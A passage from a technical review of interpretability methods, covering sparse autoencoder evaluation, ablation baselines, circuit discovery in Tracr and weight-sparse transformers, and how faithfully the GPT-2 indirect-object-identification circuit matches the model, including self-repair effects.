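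The high score hid a fault that Delisle and Tan partly fixed by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. In the models where that direction dominated, this reduced the damage from splicing by up to 44 percent with the same number of active features.

Conmy agreed that zero ablation isn't a great baseline, but said that using it kept the results comparable with Anthropic's earlier SAEs, by Bricken and colleagues, and was easier to explain than using a mean baseline. The gated SAE paper also lists every loss, so readers can rescale the scores themselves.

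The choice of baseline matters less for ranking SAEs at one point in one model. The original and zero-ablated losses are then the same for every SAE, so a lower spliced loss always means a higher score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this kind of comparison between ordinary SAEs and their new gated SAE, which computes separately which features are active and how strong they are. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a gated SAE with 13 active features on average scored 99.3 percent, while an ordinary one with 14 scored 96.8 percent. These scores rank the two correctly but make the difference look small, even though the ordinary SAE added 0.90 to the loss and the gated one only 0.21.

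A correct ranking by loss may still not show which SAE is more useful. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes, were slightly worse at reconstruction but better at separating concepts. That finding is less secure because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that two of SAEBench's tests of separation should not be used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on artificial data where the true features are known, SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well while finding almost none of those features.

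### What the SAE leaves out

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors affect GPT-2 small's predictions more than random errors of the same size. The test replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. For SAEs on the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs on attention outputs, the figure was 0.9 to 1.7 times. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall in directions that affect the model's predictions unusually strongly.

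Later work suggests that Gurnee's random errors changed the model's predictions unusually little for their size. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, but the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations from other text, or between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and scaled it to the size of the SAE's error. These errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's did, though the match varied considerably between layers.

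An earlier attempt to correct the comparison moved each activation towards another one. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this also subtracts part of the original activation, which does extra damage and makes the SAE look better than it should. So whether the SAE's errors look pathological depends on what counts as a random error. The new comparison removes most of the reason to think that SAEs make especially harmful mistakes, although the SAE still adds just as much loss.

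SAEs still don't capture some of the structure in real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by combining SAE features. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability, even when the researchers matched several statistical properties of real ones. The model's output may depend on more than which features are present and how strongly.

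Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, the vector left after subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. They tried to predict each entry of the error as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. This should often work if the SAE has failed to learn some features and those features are directions in the activation. In Gemma 2 models, these sums predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

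Larger SAEs had less linear error, as expected if they were learning more of the missing features. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active features was kept roughly constant. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed at about 12 percent of the activation's variance as the SAEs grew from 16,000 to a million features. If these trends continued, even an unlimited number of features would leave about 19 percent of the variance unexplained.

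Gao and colleagues had also found that reconstruction error levels off, and they suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause. But the nonlinear error affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of that error. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total error slightly and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Some of the lost performance will therefore probably remain unrecovered, however large researchers make this type of SAE.

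SAEs can also learn to keep the loss low without reconstructing the activation accurately. Researchers train end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's final predictions. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs often have large reconstruction errors but little effect on the output, and that they may lead the model to calculate its answer differently. A higher score from this training doesn't necessarily mean the SAE describes the activation more accurately.

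### Replacing features with written descriptions

An SAE's features are vectors, and a person still has to work out what they represent. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to automate this kind of work for neurons (single units in an MLP layer). One language model reads text that activates a neuron and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to predict when the neuron will be active. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features.

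A description can score well on such a test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores highly under Bills and colleagues' method, because it includes all the right cases and the method gives too little weight to the wrong ones. Running the model with the descriptions is a stricter test, because a feature that switches on in the wrong place changes the activation.

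Gao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 small. To save computation, they replaced English descriptions with simple token patterns, such as a particular phrase in which one word can vary. A program used the patterns to predict the strength of every feature in an SAE, and the SAE turned these predictions into an activation. In the best case, GPT-2 predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token, but it lost most of the performance that the SAE had preserved.

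Paulo and Belrose used English descriptions to predict the feature activations of the transcoder for Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Another, Llama 3 8B, read a description and a passage of text and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings so that each feature's predictions had about the same distribution as its real activations. They kept the 32 largest predictions, and the transcoder converted these into a replacement for the MLP's output.

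The result was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero, so the descriptions recovered almost none of the loss. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. The transcoder had done clearly better when it calculated the feature strengths itself, so nearly all of its advantage over zeroing came from information that the descriptions didn't supply. Replacing only a random subset of the features was worse than zeroing. Without the rescaling, a model with all its features replaced was hardly better than an untrained one.

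False alarms were the main problem. Even if each description correctly ruled out its feature 99 percent of the time, 32,768 features would produce more than 300 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The actual rate was about 80 percent, which gives roughly 6,500 false alarms. Rescaling removed many of them, but also some of the correct predictions.

A more exact rescaling did bring the model above the zero baseline, and Paulo and Belrose expect that a larger sample of predictions would help. That would take a lot of computation, since testing 10,000 passages had already taken 327 million predictions. They attribute the poor results to vague descriptions and suggest comparing pairs of very similar features when writing them, to bring out the differences. Llama 3 8B is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better predictions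 from the same descriptions.

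## Zero, mean and resampled replacements in a network with a known program

The choice of ablation affects the baseline and can also change which circuit researchers find, because they keep the parts whose replacement lowers performance. In a trained network, nobody has a correct circuit to compare the result with. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can tell from the program which parts the transformer needs.

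### A connection that carries only positions

Tracr's X-Proportion network takes a string of letters and outputs, at each letter, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. An MLP marks which letters are "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks over the current letter and all earlier ones. To select these letters, the head needs their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

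These positions are the same for every string, so the output doesn't change if the head receives what it would have received on another string of the same length. Using the mean at each position also preserves the information. Using zeros removes the information the head needs to determine which letters came first. The connection therefore has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, but not under resampling.

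Arthur Conmy and colleagues used this network in 2023 to compare three automatic ways of finding circuits. One removes connections one by one, working backwards from the output, and keeps those that make a difference. Another trains a mask to remove as much of the network as possible while preserving its output. The third uses gradients to estimate how much each removal would matter. All three used resampling or approximated it, but the "correct" circuit was the one needed under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it.

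Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to judge individual connections instead of whole components, then compared all three methods' results with both versions of the correct circuit. All three scored perfectly against the resampling version, both on X-Proportion and a second Tracr network that reverses a list. The earlier results had therefore understated the methods' accuracy.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless researchers also specify the ablation. The connection belongs in the circuit only if the task includes working out the positions. The GPT-2 name task involves a similar choice. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that identify the next word as a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select between the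 names.

When Miller and colleagues presented this example in a forum post, a reader objected that the mean over ordinary web text should work just as well as zeros for finding the first kind of circuit. Miller's group agreed that its wording had been imprecise. "Mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers say which text they averaged over.

### Removing information and adding false information

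Suppose a component outputs 5 + s, where s is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. A later part of the network reports the sign of s, but only if the total it receives is above 3. In the intact network the total is always 4 or 6, so the later part always reports a sign. It assigns a probability of 99 percent to the correct sign, or 50 percent to each sign when the total is 5.

| Replacement | Total received | Answer | Loss |
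|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | Correct, with 99% confidence | 0.01 |
| Zero | 0 | None | Depends on the rest of the network |
| Mean | 5 | 50% for each sign | 0.69 |
| Resampled | 4 or 6, from a random input | 99% confidence, but wrong half the time | 2.31 |

Zeroing removes both s and the constant 5, so the later part of the network stops producing an answer. The mean keeps the 5 and removes only s. Resampling also keeps the 5, but it supplies an s from another input, which the network uses as if it came from the actual input. The mean and the resampled activation contain equally little information about the actual input, yet resampling adds more than three times as much loss as the mean does.

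Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pythia-2.8B, on prompts about which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced everything with means, the model was right about 33 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, because the replacement always indicated the wrong sport.

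### The case for resampling

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to zero and mean ablation. The first is that they can put the network in states it never normally enters. In the example above, the total is never 5 in the intact network, so training hasn't determined how the later part responds to that value, and the 50–50 answer was only an assumption.

The second is that an unfamiliar activation can push the output in an arbitrary direction. For example, a network that predicts a number might happen to predict larger numbers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make the component look useful on inputs where the network already guesses too high, and harmful on inputs where it guesses too low. Resampling avoids this because it uses activations that the component actually produces.

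The third objection is that the network may depend on the variation that zeros and means remove. In Redwood's example, a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, is trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when M2 is zero it switches to M3 and performs almost as well. If M2's mean is also zero, both zero and mean ablation make M2 look irrelevant. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output on a different input. The network still uses this misleading output, so it performs much worse.

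### The case against it

Li and Janson want to know the best performance a network could have achieved without a component. They distinguish *deletion*, the loss of true information about the input, from *spoofing*, the addition of false information. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the component's information helped performance, but resampling usually causes both kinds.

In the simplest example, a network relies on one component to tell two inputs apart, and always gives one answer a probability of 100 percent. Without that component's information, the network should give each answer 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69. Replacing the component's activation with its activation on the other input makes the network give the correct answer a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite.

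Li and Janson also argue that resampling doesn't keep the network in familiar states. One component's activation is usually almost predictable from the others, so replacing it alone, even with a realistic value, creates a combination that the network would practically never produce.

They also discuss dropout, and their view of it is nearly the opposite of Redwood's. A network trained with dropout has learned to treat zeros as a sign that a component is missing, so zero ablation causes little spoofing and accurately measures the effect of deletion. By this standard M2 contributes little, because the network does almost as well without it. But Redwood wants to explain how the intact network gets its answer. The intact network uses M2, which resampling shows in this case and zero ablation does not.

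### Finding the least harmful constant

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as possible. Li and Janson define its constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(Mₐ(x), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, Mₐ(x) is its prediction with the activation set to a, and L measures the difference. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

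There is no formula for a*, so a computer starts from the mean and repeatedly adjusts each entry in the direction that reduces the loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes up to 1,000 of these adjustments for each component separately before searching for a circuit. Li and Janson adjust the constants during the search, because the best value for one component depends on which others the search has removed.

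The result equals the mean if the rest of the network is linear and L is squared distance. Otherwise the two can differ. In the earlier example, suppose s is +1 on 80 percent of inputs, and the log-odds of the answer rise in proportion to s. The mean total is then 5.6, which makes the network 94 percent confident that s is positive, for a loss of 0.61. A total of about 5.3 makes it 80 percent confident, which matches how often s is positive, and reduces the loss to 0.50.

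On the GPT-2 name task, Li and Janson found that, for the median component, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling, and 89 percent as much as counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names. They argue that the extra damage from mean ablation and resampling is all spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation needs carefully matched prompts, but optimal ablation can be used on any task.

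Li and Janson also searched for circuits with 1,000 connections under each method. With optimal constants outside the circuit, the KL divergence from the full model was 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

The constants may also help the circuit do something the intact model doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate unused mechanisms, but they think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would be wasting capacity. However, GPT-2 small does have backup heads for copying the name. An optimal constant can also supply a good guess. The total of 5.3 contains no information about the current input, but it does reflect the fact that s is usually positive, and the network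 can use that.

### Noise

Researchers often use noise in experiments that work in the other direction, where they corrupt the input, restore one activation from the original run, and measure how much of the performance comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They either added large random numbers to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" or replaced these words with "The Colosseum", which is resampling applied to the input.

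In GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring a few neighbouring MLP layers at a time peaked clearly around layer 16 when the researchers corrupted the input with noise. The peak was two to five times lower when they replaced the words instead. This peak had been part of the evidence that middle MLP layers retrieve facts, so the choice of corruption affects how strong that evidence looks.

On the name task, adding noise and replacing words identified different attention heads as important. One head normally helps by detecting that a name has appeared before. With noise, that head seemed to reduce performance, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda see this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study, and they recommend replacing words instead. Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, though, since replacing words gave stronger peaks than adding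 noise did on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Li and Janson used optimal constants instead of noise on similar factual prompts, also in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the best group of five attention layers brought back 43 percent of the correct answer's probability, compared with 20 percent for the best group under noise. Restoring groups around layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, brought back 2 percent, compared with 7 percent under noise. The effect therefore looked more spread out under noise than with optimal constants.

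Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a language model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to the answer of every sum. The researchers ablated the heads they thought were responsible, using zeros, means and replacements specific to each prompt. With each replacement, the model stopped adding one and got every ordinary sum right. Agreement like this makes it less likely that a result is a side effect of the replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also tests its heads under several replacements. Many papers still use only one; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, uses the mean.

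### Circuits pruned under mean ablation

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make trained networks easier to explain by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to follow.

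They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. An algorithm learned which units to keep and fixed the rest at their mean values over the training text. It searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which typically means a probability of 86 percent for the correct answer. On average, these circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

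The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues preferred mean replacement to patching between paired prompts because patching preserves whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a string or a set. The variable has the same name in both prompts, so under patching the circuit can omit the part that copies the name. The mean over the training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. The same reasoning applies to the X-Proportion network.

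They acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, resampling the units outside a circuit did much more damage than setting them to their means. They argue that strange activations should usually lower a circuit's performance, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. As a further check, they removed each circuit from the full model, which severely damaged performance. But they also rescaled the pruned model's outputs to correct its confidence, and say it is unclear whether this is justified.

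The best evidence for one of the circuits comes from predictions about the unpruned model. This circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should increase it. The unpruned model made the mistakes expected in both cases. Knowing only that the circuit gave the right answers on the original task would not have been enough to predict them.

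### Do pruned circuits match the intact model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But some of the circuits worked differently from the models they came from. One circuit chose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the full model, the relevant attention head focused on the name, but in the circuit it paid equal attention to every word. The circuit still got the right answer because the only units left for the head to read from were active mainly on names. Individual units also behaved differently, including one that was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit.

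Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. A circuit of about 30 units got this right more than 95 percent of the time. The pronoun task took about 10 units to reach a similar loss. The full model was trained on ordinary stories, which don't follow this rule, so pruning probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

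Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned a model on sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits then failed on almost every sentence with two names of the same gender, apparently because they had learned to use the second name. The full model got 81 percent of these sentences right.

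Drori replaced units with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with means. Using means might have been more faithful, but the circuit for the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 units. The experiments therefore don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, and the predictions about long lists are good evidence for at least one of them. But a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough evidence by itself, even when people can understand how it works.

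One explanation is that a search over so many units can find a set of removals whose side effects cancel out. A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an adversary choose which units outside the circuit to ablate, to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only when a particular set of other units is ablated would fail this test. The adversary would need restrictions, because otherwise it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

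Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by changing one weight at a time in the full model. They set the weight to zero, had a language model describe where this changed the predictions, and then restored the weight only where the description applied. To pass, a description had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, compared with 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model and 1.5 percent in an ordinary model with the same architecture. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but these descriptions cover only when a weight matters. A pruned circuit can also still combine the weights in a way that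 the full model doesn't.

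## One circuit in GPT-2 scored in many ways

The 26-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small is probably the most studied circuit in any language model. Wang and colleagues gave it a score of 87 percent. Later researchers kept the same circuit, changed details of the test, and got scores from below 0 to above 100 percent. They also found many sentences where the circuit and the model choose different names.

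### What the heads do

Researchers call the name task indirect object identification. For example, the correct next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

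A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit's seven groups of heads do much the same.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that it follows "John" |
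| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to produce a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the correct name if the name movers are missing |

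Several experiments support these descriptions. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover head, that name was among the head's five most favoured tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads pass on where the repeated name first appears and which name it is. Patching in outputs with the wrong name lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and outputs with the wrong position lowered it to −0.99. With both wrong, it was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

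To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept each circuit head's real output at only one position in the sentence, such as the last word for the name movers. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over sentences that had the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averages over ordinary task sentences would still have contained the information that one name is repeated. The circuit scored 87 percent on this test.

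They left the MLP layers intact, so the score doesn't test any claim about what those layers do. GPT-2 can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are missing.

### Changing the test

Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit again and changed details of the test, starting with what to replace. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads, which lets each remaining head send its real output to every later component. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the values on every connection outside the circuit. This raised the score substantially, and the median over sentences was well above 100 percent. They found this concerning because their test matches Wang and colleagues' claim more closely.

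Replacing activations with ones resampled from three-name sentences gave lower scores than replacing them with means. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections. Scores were also consistently lower when the ablation covered every position in the sentence rather than only those the circuit specifies.

The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences than the seven or so per template that Wang and colleagues had used. An average over seven sentences probably still contains traces of the particular names in them, so it acts partly like a resampled activation. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary", than when it came second.

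The result even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both pairs average 3, so dividing one average by the other gives 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80 and 200 percent, which average 140 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the percentages.

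Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if their test had given a score below 0 or above 100 percent, and might have chosen different connections. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also found that the score depends on the replacement. The circuit scored 95.6 percent with means, 90.6 percent with optimal constants and 64.4 percent with resampled activations. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 87 percent because the paper used an empty circuit as the baseline and different replacement sentences.

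A score far above 100 percent is also a failure. A circuit that scores 150 percent favors the correct name by about 5.3, compared with 3.56 for the full GPT-2, so it leaves out whatever normally lowers the margin.

### Scores on single sentences

Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. They argue that a good explanation should have similar scores across a task. Otherwise the researchers may have chosen a circuit whose errors happen to balance out.

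The most extreme scores probably don't mean much. If the model prefers the correct name by only 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 2, the score is 20,000 percent, although a gap of 2 is not extraordinary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* shows that, on the name task and two others, extreme scores usually came from sentences where the model had almost no preference. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences. Some scores remained extreme even when the researchers found a separate circuit for each sentence. They conclude that most of the variation between sentences is harmless.

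Division by small numbers is less likely to explain the wide range in the middle half. According to Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, the standard deviation of the model's logit difference is about 30 percent of the mean. The logit difference should therefore be between about 2.5 and 4.6 on most sentences, far enough from zero to give a meaningful percentage. At the average of 3.56, a range of 50 points means that the circuit's logit difference varies by about 1.8.

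Variengien also tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. The results were very noisy, and he suspected that different names activate different structures in the model. He guessed that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the high logit difference, but that many more paths matter and have no short description. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that a model uses different circuits for different sentence templates, including on the name task. A circuit chosen for its average score over 15 templates may therefore combine several mechanisms without completely describing any of them.

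### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits made the same mistakes. They compared only the two names in each sentence, so any circuit that didn't reproduce a mistake chose the correct name.

They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one by one, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three use KL divergence to measure how closely a circuit matches the model's full output distribution, so they don't reward a circuit for correcting the model. These are the results with mean ablation.

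| Circuit | Size | Score | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The circuit with the highest score reproduced the fewest of GPT-2's mistakes. Overall agreement would not have revealed this problem either, because GPT-2 rarely makes mistakes. A program that always gave the correct name, using no information about the model, would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1 percent of all sentences, while Wang and colleagues' circuit agrees on about 98.8 percent.

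With resampling, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 40.6 percent of the model's mistakes, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 91.2 percent. Some of the additional matches are probably coincidental, since a circuit that makes more mistakes will share more of the model's mistakes by chance.

Narrow margins explain little of why Wang and colleagues' circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. If the model only slightly prefers the wrong name, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the answer, even if the circuit has the right mechanism. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired mistakes with correct answers that the model had given by nearly the same margin, finding matches for 805 of the 884 mistakes. On these pairs, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with 94.9 percent of the correct answers and 14.8 percent of the mistakes. Narrow margins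 explain more for EAP-IG. Its agreement on correct answers fell to 81.9 percent with matching, and the gap between its agreement on correct answers and on mistakes shrank from 57 to 40 points.

On some other tasks, close calls explain most or all of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One circuit for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0 percent of all the model's correct answers, but with only 46.7 percent of the correct answers that were as close as its mistakes. It reproduced 54.9 percent of the mistakes, so the gap reversed. But for Gemma 2 2B on the easier ARC questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes. An EAP-IG circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions agreed with slightly more mistakes than correct answers even before matching for closeness.

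A shortage of mistakes in the data used to find circuits does not seem to fully explain why circuits reproduce mistakes poorly. Gemma was wrong on 38 percent of the harder ARC questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections reproduced only 54.4 percent of Gemma's mistakes, compared with 80.3 percent of its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in the ACDC search on the name task, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

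### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that Wang and colleagues had left out and that could account for the mistakes. They started with the original circuit and restored the outputs of other heads at particular positions, favoring additions that reproduced mistakes without changing many correct answers. They ended up with 63 additions, which more than tripled the size of the circuit.

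On 26,000 new sentences, restoring the heads raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced 17 to 41 percent of the mistakes. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced 20 percent, with the same loss of correct answers. The restored heads therefore contain information about which sentences the model gets wrong. Under resampling, restoring them raised agreement on both mistakes and correct answers.

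One of the sentences was "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which GPT-2 completes with "Courtney". In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, the larger circuit predicted the correct name when the restored heads received information about "snack" instead of the sentence's actual object. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. When Zhang and colleagues held the outputs of those heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

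The original heads can thus produce the wrong name if they receive certain inputs, some of which the original circuit had replaced with averages. Zhang and colleagues traced a smaller number of mistakes to first-layer heads that change how later heads find the correct name. Neither effect is part of the three-step account, in which only the names matter.

### When other heads take over

Researchers often judge a component's importance by how much performance falls without it. This can be misleading. Removing GPT-2's three name movers lowered performance by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated, and one of the negative name movers even began to help. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the compensating heads as backups, but only four closely resemble the name movers.

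A simpler circuit shows why the backups matter for completeness. Wang and colleagues tested 13 heads from the main groups, without any backup or negative name movers. They report a performance gap of 0.1 between this circuit and the full model, compared with 0.46 for all 26 heads, so the simpler circuit has the better score. But when they removed the same heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model often performed much better, because it still had its backups. The 26-head circuit did better on this test, although a search for the removals that produced the largest gaps found similarly large ones for both circuits.

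The completeness test has its own flaws. Arcuschin and a co-author showed that removing a component from an incomplete circuit can sometimes make it "complete". They also found that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions and still contain a smaller circuit that meets all three.

Compensation also happens in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's preferred answer, then how much that logit fell when they resampled the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because later layers that rely on the missing output should also do worse.

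Ablating a layer can understate its direct contribution to the answer, for two reasons. Ablating an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit, so a layer that directly contributes 2 to the logit could seem to contribute only 0.6.

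Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training included dropout. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary. They conjecture that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would favour networks that can work without those parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, which they call self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it more than made up for the missing head.

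Part of the repair, possibly 30 percent, requires no backup component. Before a model calculates its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda saw this on 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most when they replaced its output with a resampled one, on 99 percent when they used the mean and on 100 percent when they used zeros. The choice of replacement affects both the amount of repair and the information removed.

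Self-repair makes it harder to decide what belongs in a circuit. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that produces the effect in the intact network or the layers that would compensate for its loss. A researcher could leave out most of the backup heads when explaining how GPT-2 normally finds the name, but would need them to predict what happens after an intervention. Self-repair also means that a small drop in performance after removing a component is weak evidence that the intact network doesn't use it.

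### Worst-case sentences

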